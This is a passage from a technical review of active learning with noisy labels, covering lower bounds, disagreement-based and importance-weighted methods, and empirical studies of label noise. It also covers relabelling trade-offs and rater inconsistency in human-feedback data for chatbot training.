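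Perfect labels do not restore the saving if no available classifier fits them all. Suppose the learner can choose only between "always harmful" and "always harmless", and 51% of messages are truly harmful, in no pattern it can use. Each correct label gives it information about only that message, so it must again estimate the majority from a random sample. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy note that two classifiers are enough to prove this result. The classifiers available to a real message filter are unlikely to include a perfect rule for harmfulness, so the saving may be lost even when labellers are careful.

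The general lower bound uses the error rate ν of the best available classifier, measured against the recorded labels. For any set of classifiers and any ν above ε, Kääriäinen constructed data on which every active learner needs at least on the order of ν²/ε² labels to reach an error rate of ν + ε with a probability above one half. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened this to

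d × ν²/ε²

where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns the classifiers can fit. With ν = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 400 × d labels, up to a constant.

Balcan and Hanneke describe the hard case behind this bound. One very common kind of message always gets the same label, while labellers split almost evenly on each of d − 1 rarer kinds. For ν = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the rarer kinds together make up 44% of messages, and labellers choose the more common label on each 54.5% of the time. The learner can skip the common kind, but it must still collect enough labels on each rarer kind to tell which label is more common.

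This is consistent with the success of bisection with voting in the threshold example, where ν was also 0.2, because the noise there was spread evenly and every question had a clear majority answer. In the hard case, the same total noise is concentrated on exactly the messages the learner needs to ask about. Kääriäinen concluded that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning". Whether this applies to a given project depends on which examples its labellers get wrong.

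The benefit of choosing examples also depends on which classifiers the learner considers. Suppose harmful messages occupied a narrow interval of scores instead of everything above a threshold. Until the learner asked about a message inside the interval, every answer would be "harmless" and would rule out few of the possible intervals. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) measures this difficulty with the star number, which is the size of the largest set of messages where, for each message, some classifier differs from a fixed reference classifier on that message and no other in the set. With noise-free labels and the least favourable arrangement of messages, the number of labels needed grows more slowly than in passive learning, as the allowed error shrinks, only if the star number is finite. The pattern is similar when the noise stays below a fixed limit.

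### Ruling out classifiers with confidence

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) designed A² (short for "agnostic active"), the first general active-learning method with guarantees for arbitrary noise. It keeps every classifier that could still be the best and requests labels only for messages on which those classifiers disagree.

For the threshold, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Label a random sample of messages.
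2. For each possible threshold, calculate a range that very probably contains its true error rate.
3. Discard a threshold if the bottom of its range lies above the top of another threshold's range.
4. Draw the next random sample only from messages on which the remaining thresholds disagree, and return to step 2.

Suppose the thresholds between 0.2 and 0.45 remain. A message scoring 0.1 is harmless under all of them, so its label would change all their error rates equally and couldn't help choose between them. The learner therefore requests labels only for messages scoring between 0.2 and 0.45. Unlike bisection, it never discards a threshold because of a single label. It samples at random within that range, so it compares the remaining thresholds fairly.

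According to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), this method never does significantly worse than passive learning. How much better it does depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks, which is measured by the disagreement coefficient κ. If the remaining classifiers each differ from the best one on at most a share ρ of messages, the region of disagreement contains at most a share κ × ρ of messages. For thresholds, κ is 2, because the region can cover a share ρ of messages on each side of the best threshold.

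*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives the standard bound for later methods of this kind as roughly

κ × (d × log(1/ε) + d × ν²/ε²)

The first term reflects the exponential saving in labels, and the second reflects the extra labels needed because of noise. While ε is larger than ν, the first term dominates. If ν is 5%, a learner can get within 5 percentage points of the best error rate with few labels. At ε = 0.5%, the factor ν²/ε² is 100, and at ε = 0.05% it is 10,000. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) similarly states that the exponential speed-up of A² has been proven only for low accuracy and a few simple cases, including thresholds.

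Passive learning needs on the order of d × ν/ε² labels, so the noise term in the active bound is smaller by a factor of ν but larger by a factor of κ. If κ is large, active learning may not reduce the number of labels needed. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that a different algorithm removes κ from the leading term. For every set of classifiers, this makes the noise term smaller than in passive learning by a factor proportional to ν. If ν is 5%, the active learner could need about one twentieth as many labels, before constants and lower-order terms. This reduction is useful, though far smaller than the exponential one.

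These guarantees are hard to use with neural networks. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the early methods normally had to list every possible classifier, which is usually impossible, and relied on loose error bounds that could lead them to request far more labels than necessary. Choosing which labels to request is also computationally hard. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that comes within a logarithmic factor of the fewest possible labels on each problem. It also proves that guaranteeing substantially better results on all problems is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known.

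Letting the classifier abstain is another way to avoid the lower bound. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy count each abstention as 0.49 of an error, slightly less than the 0.5 expected from a random guess. On the remark that splits labellers 51% to 49%, the classifier can therefore match the best possible answer by abstaining, without requesting any labels. For thresholds, the number of labels needed then grows only as the square of log(1/ε), regardless of the noise. But their bound also contains the factor 1/p², where p is the difference between 0.5 and the penalty for abstaining. With a penalty of 0.49, p is 0.01 and the factor is 10,000.

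A message filter could abstain by sending the message to a moderator. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes a related method that abstains only on messages where labellers are almost evenly split. This avoids "noise-seeking", where active learners tend to request labels for questions without a clear answer.

### Importance weighting

A sample chosen by the learner no longer gives the right gradient on average, but the learner can correct this if it knows how likely it was to choose each message. In the method of Beygelzimer and colleagues, the learner looks at each incoming message and sets a probability p of requesting its label. If it requests the label, it gives that message a weight of 1/p in training.

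A learner might request every label near the boundary but only one in ten elsewhere, and count each label from elsewhere ten times. In general, if it requests a message's label with probability p and weights the resulting gradient by 1/p, the message contributes p × (1/p) = 1 times its gradient on average, as it would if the learner requested every label. The learner can no longer ignore a cluster permanently, provided p never falls to zero there. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this method converges to the best available classifier for any distribution of messages and labels, as long as p stays above some positive minimum.

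The weights make training more variable. A label with a weight of ten moves the parameters ten times as far as it would with a weight of one, whether the label is right or wrong. The errors still cancel on average, but this takes more examples. The general guarantee is that the learner needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels as a passive learner, where p_min is its smallest probability of selecting an example for labelling. If p_min is 0.1, this worst-case factor is 200.

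To limit this cost, Beygelzimer and colleagues set p to the largest difference in loss that the remaining classifiers could have on the message. If they all make similar predictions, the label would reveal little, so the learner rarely requests it. With this rule, the learner is never much worse than a passive one. Out of T messages, it requests a number of labels roughly proportional to

L* × T + √(T × ln N)

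where L* is the lowest achievable average loss and N is the number of classifiers. If L* is 0.05, the learner keeps requesting labels for at least several percent of messages, however long it runs. By the lower bound above, no active learner can avoid a cost of this kind in the worst case. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) develops a successor that does not need to keep track of which classifiers remain, and proves larger savings when all classifiers with a low error rate make similar predictions.

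Importance weighting corrects for the choice of messages but not for errors in the labels. It restores the average gradient of passive training, so with cross-entropy it also restores the distortion that label noise causes for confident predictions. Plain uncertainty sampling largely avoids that distortion but can miss clusters. A learner that uses importance weights would therefore gain more from a symmetric loss than one that uses plain uncertainty sampling.

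### Linear classifiers

Linear classifiers are the main case between one-dimensional thresholds and neural networks. A simple perceptron stores a weight vector w and classifies a message with features x as harmful if the weighted sum w · x is positive. When it makes a mistake, it adjusts w to move w · x towards the correct sign. An active perceptron requests a label only when w · x is close to zero.

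Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni analysed such a learner in 2005. For perfectly separable messages spread evenly over a sphere, the number of labels it needs grows only with log(1/ε). The learner narrows its band after a run of correct predictions, and wrong labels interrupt these runs. At η = 0.2, even a perfect classifier agrees with 20 labels in a row only about 1% of the time, so the band may hardly narrow. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that if the data are not separable, this learner may fail to reach the best classifier even with unlimited labels.

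Yan and Zhang (2017) adapted the perceptron to label noise whose rate stays below a limit η, where η is less than 1/2. Their learner keeps the band in which it requests labels fixed for a whole phase, long enough for wrong labels to cancel out, and then narrows it. The number of labels needed grows roughly as d/(1 − 2η)² × log(1/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the target error. Noise multiplies the number of labels needed by the usual factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², but the exponential saving remains. The proof assumes that messages are spread evenly over a sphere, which is not true of real text.

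Tsybakov noise is harder to handle because a few messages can have noise rates arbitrarily close to 1/2. Many efficient methods repeatedly minimise a convex loss on messages near the boundary, and their proofs require a small error rate there. Under Tsybakov noise, even the best classifier may do little better than guessing on messages in a narrow band around the boundary.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, instead minimise a smoothed error rate, much like the one that uncertainty sampling follows. Their loss is

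1/(1 + e^(m/σ))

where m is the label times the message's distance from the boundary and σ sets the amount of smoothing. The loss is not convex, but they prove that wherever its gradient is small enough, w points close to either the best direction or its exact opposite. The poor local minima of Mussmann and Liang's four clusters cannot occur here, because Li and Zhang assume that a linear rule is the best possible classifier. They also assume that the features are neither too concentrated nor too widely scattered.

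At each step, the learner draws a random message and decides at random whether to request its label. The probability of a request is 1/4 for a message on the boundary, about 4.5% at a distance of 3σ, and negligible at 10σ. If the learner requests no label, it records a gradient of zero. Otherwise, it divides the gradient by the probability of the request. This is importance weighting again, so the average gradient is correct. The learner takes as many steps as a passive version would, but most of them need no label.

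It repeats the whole procedure several times and keeps the run with the smallest estimated gradient. It then uses the labels of a modest number of randomly chosen examples to choose between w and −w.

To state the label bound, write τ for the Tsybakov parameter, which lies between 0 and 1. The exponent b used earlier equals τ/(1 − τ). Larger values of τ mean fewer ambiguous messages. For τ above 1/3, Li and Zhang's method needs at most on the order of

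d × (1/ε)^((8 − 6τ)/(3τ − 1))

labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the error rate in excess of the best linear classifier's. The table compares the powers of 1/ε in three bounds. The figures in brackets are the resulting factors at ε = 0.01, without constants or the factor d.

| Noise level | Li and Zhang | Zhang and Li (2021) | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.8 (b = 4) | 2.29 (37,000) | 0.67 (22) | 0.4 (6) |
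| τ = 0.5 (b = 1) | 10 (10²⁰) | no guarantee | 1 (100) |

At τ = 0.8, an earlier method by Zhang and Li has a much better guarantee. The new method's guarantee is better only when τ is below about 0.57, and the earlier guarantee stops at 0.5. At τ = 0.5, however, the new method's bound of 10²⁰ labels is too large to be useful. It shows only that the number of labels grows as a fixed power of 1/ε. The method may need far fewer labels in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

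Some methods match the lower bound. *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (2014) gives one that adapts to an unknown noise level. But these methods directly minimise the number of errors on the labelled messages, which is NP-hard in general. Nobody has yet found an efficient method that matches the bound for every τ.

The threshold with unreliable borderline labels is an example of τ = 0.5. Misplacing the threshold by 0.001 raises the disagreement with the recorded labels by only 0.000005, because the labels near the threshold are nearly random. If ε is this increase in disagreement, the SGD-style learner needs about 0.05/ε labels, so the number grows as 1/ε, as in the lower bound. But if each borderline message has a right answer that matters, the relevant error is 0.001, and the number of labels grows as the inverse square of that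 error.

### Gradients from partial answers

Besides choosing which message to ask about, the learner can ask an easier question, such as whether the label belongs to some set. *Active Labeling* (Cabannes, Bach and colleagues, 2022) shows that such partial answers can provide gradients that are correct on average.

Suppose a filter predicts a message's severity from 0 to 100, and labellers find it hard to give an exact number. If the model predicts 60, the learner can ask labellers whether the message is more severe than that. When the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label, its gradient with respect to the prediction is +1 if the prediction is too high and −1 if it is too low. The yes-or-no answer therefore determines the gradient, and the exact number would add nothing to that step. This is the SGD-style threshold learner with the threshold replaced by a prediction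 that varies between messages.

When a label consists of several numbers, such as separate ratings for insults, threats and sexual content, the learner picks a random direction in the space of ratings. It asks the labeller which side of its current prediction the true label lies on along that direction, then moves the prediction along it towards that side. A single step may point largely the wrong way, but the average step over all directions points straight from the prediction to the label.

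Cabannes and colleagues prove that, for models linear in a fixed set of features, the expected excess loss after T questions is at most proportional to m^(3/2)/√T, where m is the number of ratings. The proof assumes that the learner uses a constant step length proportional to 1/√T and averages the parameters over all steps. A step length that shrinks as 1/√t works almost as well and doesn't require the learner to know T in advance. They also prove that no learner can improve on the 1/√T rate in the worst case, even with complete labels. Partial answers therefore increase the worst-case excess loss by at most a factor that doesn't depend on T but grows with m.

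Their analysis allows true severity ratings to vary between similar messages, but it assumes that labellers answer each question correctly. If labellers give the wrong answer with a fixed probability η, the average gradient shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η but keeps its direction, so the same guarantee requires 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many questions. In practice, labellers would probably err mostly on questions where the prediction is already close to the label. The signal would then fade as the model improved, as it does when the messages around a threshold are ambiguous.

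## Do noisy labellers spoil active learning in practice?

Wrong labels can make active selection worse than random selection, but the noise rate at which this happens varies between experiments. In one study, active selection still did slightly better than random selection with 30% of the labels wrong. In others it did worse, sometimes because the learner requested most of its labels for examples that no labeller could label reliably.

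### Noise concentrated in one part of the data

Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case in *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*. ("Heteroskedastic" means that the amount of noise varies across the data.) To ordinary images from CIFAR-10, or from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they added images with random labels until these made up 80% of the pool. In the hardest version, the added images were repeated copies of pictures from a single class. They trained an 18-layer network on 2,000 labelled images, then used active learning to choose 1,000 more to label in each of ten rounds.

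The table gives results for this version. Coreset picks images that the network represents internally in a different way from those already labelled. BADGE picks a varied set of images that the network is uncertain about.

| Selection rule | CIFAR-10, ordinary images among those chosen | CIFAR-10, accuracy | SVHN, ordinary images among those chosen | SVHN, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 32% | 20% | 54% |
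| Least confidence | 11% | 27% | 10% | 30% |
| Smallest margin | 11% | 30% | 8% | 38% |
| Coreset | 94% | 40% | 100% | 66% |
| BADGE | 81% | 39% | 90% | 60% |

The two uncertainty rules chose even fewer useful images than random selection did. A network that sees random labels on similar images learns to give every class about the same probability, so it stays most uncertain about the images of that kind still in the pool. The learner requests more of them in the next round, and the new labels leave the network just as uncertain.

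Coreset and BADGE avoided this problem partly because the noisy images were so alike. Khosla and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain a limited number of distinct noisy images. Sarcastic insults all differ in wording, so a rule that selects for variety would probably not skip them so easily.

Small differences between uncertainty rules can also matter. In another version, the noisy images were plain squares in 100 colours, each with a label drawn at random from three options. On CIFAR-10, 47% of the images chosen by least confidence were ordinary ones, compared with 5% for smallest margin. This is probably because the network gives each of the three options a probability of about a third, which is fairly confident for a ten-class problem but leaves almost no gap between the top two.

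### Uncertainty that more labels would reduce

A message filter might give a probability of 0.5 to two different messages. One contains a slang word the model has never seen. The model could learn its meaning from a few labels, so researchers call this uncertainty epistemic, or reducible. The other message is "somebody should teach him a lesson", and labellers split evenly on it. A thousand labels would confirm the split and leave the probability near 0.5, so researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, or irreducible.

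Comparing several models trained on the same data might distinguish these cases, which a single model's probability cannot do. Suppose two models give the slang message probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average prediction, 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, estimates how much the learner would learn from a label. If both models give the ambiguous remark a probability of 0.5, the difference is zero.

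A rule called BALD selects the examples on which the models disagree most. In Khosla and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, 81% of the images it chose were ordinary when the noisy images were plain black, but only 12% when the noisy images came from a real class. The rule is sound in principle, but depends on how well the models' disagreement reflects what they have yet to learn.

Khosla and colleagues instead propose choosing images by how much the network's treatment of them changes during training. They keep a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the main network's past weights. On easy images, both networks soon do well. On images with random labels, both soon settle on a poor answer. On difficult images with correct labels, the main network keeps improving and the averaged copy lags behind. Their method, LHD, therefore selects a varied set of images on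 which the two networks differ most.

The network also trains further on unlabelled images that it classifies with more than 80% probability, using its own predictions as labels. In the hardest CIFAR-10 version, LHD alone reached 40% accuracy, about the same as Coreset. With the extra training, LHD reached 64%, Coreset 53%, least confidence 50% and random selection 43%.

With the extra training, least confidence beat random selection when 80% of the pool was noisy. When only 20% was noisy, it scored 55% and random selection 57%. If noise alone decided which rule was better, random selection's lead should have grown with more noise. The extra training apparently changed which images looked uncertain, since 88% of the images that least confidence chose from the noisier pool were now ordinary ones.

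### Noise that rises with the model's uncertainty

Human labellers are more likely to make mistakes on hard cases than to label a whole class at random. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues simulated such mistakes on five data sets, including spam emails and heart disease records. They requested between about 120 and 28,000 labels per data set over ten rounds. The labellers' accuracies ranged from 50% to 95%.

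When each example went to a random labeller, random selection did better than entropy selection on four of the five data sets. On spam, its F1 score was 0.904, against 0.879 for entropy selection. (F1 combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter catches.) Entropy selection did better on the fifth data set, a set of radar signals, with 0.915 against 0.907, which contradicts the claim in the paper's text that random selection did better on all five. With a second noise model, random selection did better on three of the five.

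The simulation's design makes this outcome more likely. In the first noise model, a label is wrong whenever the classifier's entropy times the labeller's inaccuracy is at least 0.2. A labeller with 60% accuracy therefore mislabels every example with an entropy of 0.5 or more and labels the rest correctly. Real labellers are less predictable, and a model's uncertainty only roughly matches theirs, especially early in training.

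In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) measured difficulty with a separate model instead. Uy trained a simple linear classifier on each of three tables of measurements, from tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. Each run began with 20 trusted labels and added five at a time until it had 120, with examples chosen either at random or by smallest margin. One noise model gave every example the same chance of a wrong label, and the other gave harder examples a higher chance, though always below 45%. Average noise rates went up to 30%.

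With correct labels, active selection raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points over the whole range of budgets. It kept an average advantage under both noise models at every noise rate tested. On the tumour data, at noise rates from 2.5% to 20%, noise on hard examples reduced this advantage by about one point more than evenly spread noise did. The other two data sets showed no reliable difference between the effects of the two kinds of noise.

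Noise on hard examples could hurt an active learner because the learner collects more wrong labels, or because each wrong label lies near the boundary and so does more damage. To separate these effects, Uy gave the learner evenly spread noise at a higher rate, so that it collected about as many wrong labels as it had with noise on hard examples. None of the 24 comparisons gave reliable evidence that errors on hard examples did more damage. On the telescope data, they did reliably less damage at two noise rates. Uy warns that this does not prove that the location of errors is harmless.

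This preprint tests only small budgets and synthetic noise, and the 20 trusted labels protect the learner from a bad start. But its result fits the theory described earlier, in which random errors mostly just slow uncertainty sampling down. A linear classifier with a penalty on large parameters also has little capacity to memorise wrong labels.

Experiments with deep networks are less favourable to active learning. Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025), in *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned pretrained image models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with symmetric label noise at rates from 0% to 90%. Entropy selection and a method designed for noisy labels meaningfully improved accuracy only at moderate noise rates. Models trained on the images these methods selected also gave less reliable probabilities than models trained on randomly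 chosen images, especially when the noise was high. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, report that a standard active-learning rule beat random selection with clean labels but lost to it under moderate noise.

Even without label noise, active selection can do better than random selection on one measure and worse on another. On Uy's telescope data with clean labels, active selection improved balanced accuracy at 120 labels by 1.1 points. But when the classifier could raise false alarms on at most 10% of background events, its detection rate for real signals was 9.2 points lower than after random selection. A company that can tolerate few wrongly deleted messages should therefore compare selection rules at the false-alarm rate it intends to use.

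### Filtering suspect labels between rounds

An active learner can check its labels before it chooses the next batch. In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) designed a method for budgets of a few labels per class. They note that at such budgets, uncertainty rules can do worse than random selection, and choosing typical examples that represent many others works better. A wrong label on a typical example is harmful because the learner treats the whole neighbourhood as covered.

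Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a small batch of typical examples, one for each class on average, and have them labelled.
2. Train several simple classifiers, each on part of the labelled data, and flag any label with which fewer than half of them agree.
3. Treat the neighbourhoods of flagged examples as still uncovered.
4. Choose the next batch from the uncovered neighbourhoods, without going back to the flagged examples themselves.

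Shafir and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, at symmetric noise rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. It generally did better than the same selection rule without the filter. Some of the improvement could come from removing wrong labels before training, so they removed suspect labels for every method they compared. They also tried a perfect filter, and the improvement remained. Identifying suspect labels therefore improves the selection itself.

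Human errors need more care because they cluster. If labellers cannot tell two kinds of fish apart, the learner could keep returning to the same neighbourhood and collecting more wrong labels. Shafir and colleagues therefore lowered the priority of neighbourhoods with suspect labels, and lowered it further when the estimated noise rate was higher. On CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the human labels are wrong, this version generally did slightly better than both the original rule and the simpler filter.

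Other filters use information beyond the label itself. *Exploiting Context for Robustness to Label Noise in Active Learning* (Paul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that looks for labels that don't fit their context. A photograph that contains a bed and a lamp probably shows a bedroom, so the label "street" would be suspect. The method learns these relationships from an initial set of correct labels, so a project without trusted labels cannot use it as designed.

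Any such filter may discard correct labels on unusual examples, which are often the most useful to a learner. Shafir and colleagues partly guard against this by returning at least 10% of the flagged examples, chosen at random, to the trusted set before each new selection.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can replace the human labeller or check the labels. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025), small models pick out the labels that look wrong, and a large language model relabels those examples. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) combines labels from several small language models and treats disagreement among them as a sign of unreliability. It reports performance comparable to human annotation and better than any single-model baseline.

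Language models are attractive for repeated labelling because they are cheap, but running one model again on the same example may only repeat its mistake. Using several models can help where their errors differ, but models trained on similar text may all mislabel text in the same dialect. Their agreement would then make a wrong label look reliable.

### Ask again or label something new?

A team with a fixed budget must choose between relabelling old examples and labelling new ones. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, found that repeated labelling can improve a model when labels are noisy, but not always. The advantage is clearer when the examples themselves also cost money. Relabelling carefully chosen examples was generally better than relabelling all of them.

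In *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2018) prove that labelling many examples once each is better than labelling fewer examples several times, provided that the supply of free examples is unlimited and the labellers' quality is above some threshold.

The section on cancellation gave the rule that n noisy labels are about as useful as (1 − 2η)² × n clean ones. This gives a rough comparison for 1,000 two-class labels, assuming that errors are independent and that repeated labels are combined by majority vote.

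| Plan | Wrong labels at η = 0.2 | Worth in clean labels | Wrong labels at η = 0.4 | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, one label each | 20% | 360 | 40% | 40 |
| 333 examples, three labels each | 10% | 209 | 35% | 29 |
| 200 examples, five labels each | 6% | 156 | 32% | 27 |

One label per example is better at both noise rates, because a vote discards some of the information in the labels it combines. But this can change if the examples also cost money. By the same rule, three labels per example are better when an example costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label at η = 0.2, or 0.7 times as much at η = 0.4.

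The rule also assumes that the model averages over similar examples. A network that memorises its training labels can have roughly the same error rate as those labels. For such a network, taking the majority of three labels per example could halve the error caused by noise at η = 0.2, from 20% to 10%, which may outweigh the loss of two thirds of the examples. At η = 0.4, it would reduce the error only from 40% to 35%. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) likewise concludes that whether to relabel depends on the budget, the workers' accuracy and how flexible the classifier is.

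Majority voting beat single labels on three of Ahadi and colleagues' five data sets. On the spam data set, with entropy selection, labelling about 160 emails by majority vote gave an F1 score of 0.923, compared with 0.879 for labelling about 2,580 emails once each. Even on the most uncertain email in that simulation, slightly under half of the labellers would err on average, so the majority was usually right.

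### Checking only the suspect labels

Rechecking only the labels that look wrong can make better use of a labelling budget. In *CorrActive Learning*, Nallapati, Surdeanu and Manning trained a classifier on noisy labels for court records, then asked a legal expert to recheck the records for which the classifier most confidently predicted a different label. The expert checked about 160 records and corrected about 100 of them.

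In a simulation with 20% of about 5,000 labels wrong, the method requested about 820 checks, and about 80% of the labels it flagged were wrong. When fewer than about 25% of labels were wrong, the classifier improved faster with these checks than with random ones, except in the first few rounds. At higher rates, the classifier had learned too many of the errors to detect them.

Suppose a project could achieve the same detection rates with 1,000 labels at η = 0.2. It would buy about 859 new labels and spend the other 141 on rechecks, replacing the old label each time. The outcome depends on who does the rechecking:

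| Who rechecks the suspect labels | Wrong labels left | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| An expert who makes no mistakes | 7% | 640 |
| Labellers who err 20% of the time, independently | 10% | 550 |
| Labellers who repeat every earlier mistake | 20% | 310 |

The first two plans beat buying only new labels, which yields 360 clean ones, and the last does worse. These figures are optimistic because a classifier trained on 859 labels would probably be worse at finding errors than one trained on 5,000. At η = 0.4, detection could be little better than chance. If random rechecks replaced the old labels, 40% of the labels would still be wrong, and the project would have paid for 141 labels and gained nothing.

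Forhad and Shi spend 20% of their budget rechecking suspect labels, which they find with a classifier trained on the network's internal features. They report higher accuracy than without rechecking, but their theoretical argument greatly overstates the benefit. It uses the Poisson distribution, a model for counts of rare events, to calculate the chance that an example stays mislabelled after repeated checks. With three checks at a 40% noise rate, the formula gives 0.7%, whereas a majority of three independent labels would be wrong 35% of the time.

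Plain uncertainty sampling is a poor way to choose which examples to relabel. In *Re-active Learning* (2016), Lin, Mausam and Weld show that it can get stuck on the same examples. If labellers split evenly on an example, it stays uncertain after every new label, so the learner keeps requesting more. They propose choosing the example whose next label would change the classifier's predictions most, whether or not it has been labelled before.

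Shared errors weaken all of these methods. Suppose every labeller mislabels the same 10% of messages and errs independently on 11% of the rest, which again makes 20% of labels wrong. A majority vote of three labellers then leaves 13% wrong, compared with 10% if all the errors were independent, and adding more labellers can't bring this below the 10% that everyone mislabels. Shafir and colleagues avoid rechecks partly for this reason. They assume the same annotator would probably repeat the mistake, and the pool contains enough similar examples to label instead. But if the annotator misunderstands the whole category, similar examples will get the same wrong label.

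### Which labellers to trust

If labellers differ in accuracy, the learner can send them different examples or give their votes different weights. The simplest way to measure accuracy is with gold questions, which an expert has already answered. Even 50 gold questions give only a rough estimate, since a labeller who is right 80% of the time could easily score anywhere between 69% and 91%.

Ahadi and colleagues use gold questions to estimate how each labeller's error rate rises with the model's uncertainty. Their method sends the most uncertain examples to the best labellers and skips any pairing whose predicted noise is too high. It scored highest on four of the five data sets under the first noise model, and on all five under the second. But the method's limit for skipping pairings, 0.2, was also the threshold above which the simulation made labels wrong. With accurate noise predictions,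 the method could therefore avoid every error, which no real project could expect.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each labeller's accuracy from overlapping labels, without gold questions. It starts with a majority vote, measures how often each labeller agrees with the result, gives the more reliable labellers more weight, and repeats. With two classes and independent errors, the best weight for a labeller with error rate η is log((1 − η)/η), so one labeller with a 10% error rate outweighs five with a 40% error rate. When labellers share mistakes, their agreement inflates their estimated accuracy, and the method gives them too much weight.

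Khetan and colleagues estimate each worker's accuracy by comparing the worker's labels with the model's predictions rather than with other workers' labels, so they need only one label per example. They then retrain the model using those estimates. The model's own errors can distort the estimates, particularly in the early rounds of active learning.

All these methods assume that each example has one right answer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) considers cases where labellers may legitimately differ. The learner then has to choose which person or language model to ask, as well as which example to ask about. A labeller from a minority may supply a view that a majority vote would remove.

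### When does active selection still pay?

Before committing its budget, a project can estimate how much noise would weaken the labels by having two people independently label a few hundred random messages and a few hundred that the learner has chosen. If both people err at rate η, they disagree on a share 2η(1 − η) of the messages. Disagreement on 18% of the random messages would imply an error rate of 10%, and disagreement on 42% of the chosen ones an error rate of 30%. By the rule used above, a label on a chosen message would then carry a quarter of the signal of a label on a random one, so the chosen messages would have to be at least four times as useful to compensate. When both people make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so an expert should also check a sample.

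Active selection can meet that standard when the class of interest is rare, as OpenAI's gains with rare kinds of harmful message suggest. It is much less likely to do so on a balanced task where selection improves accuracy by only a point or two, as in Uy's experiments, and where labellers struggle with the same cases as the model. A safer plan for such tasks is to label a varied or random sample and keep some of the budget for rechecking suspect labels, if a more reliable labeller is available.

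## Are human errors the kind that cancels?

Slips and arbitrary choices vary from person to person, so they largely average out. But a model with enough labels learns the mistakes that most people make on the same kind of question, because those don't average out. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

### How often do raters contradict themselves?

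Chatbot companies ask people to rate answers or choose the better of two, then train their models to produce answers people would rate highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works as intended only if the ratings reflect stable judgements.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked this in two public data sets. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The requests included three pairs that meant the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by at most 15 points in 71% of comparisons, but by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

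In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. The median rater's scores differed that much in 56% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the overall 20%, unless a few consistent raters supplied many of the pairs or the median leaves out raters who never contradicted themselves.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 contradictions in which the exchange was identical both times. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion. For example, one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attributed another 14 to opinions formed on the spot. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four contradictions seemed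 to come from carelessness, and one from a real view that had not settled.

Arbitrary scores for a greeting should average out over many ratings. Scores that depend on the wording may not average out, because the same wording may push everyone who reads it the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when a 10% death rate is described as a 90% survival rate. Asking more people the same question would not remove such an effect, but varying the wording could.

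### Does inconsistency have a direction?

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistent raters only added random noise, the two averages would match. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

This doesn't show that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong, because there are no correct labels to compare them with and the consistent raters may just be stricter. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. The scale could contribute too, since someone who gives nearly everything 100 has little room for inconsistency. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, although the abstract presents them as the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Dropping one half would move the average by only about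 half as much.

Still, a project could not easily have avoided the problem by choosing its raters better, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a trained model.

### What repeated ratings cannot reveal

It helps to split the error in a rating into three parts: an error that all raters share, the personal leaning of one rater, and a momentary fluctuation. If the personal and momentary parts are independent between raters, then

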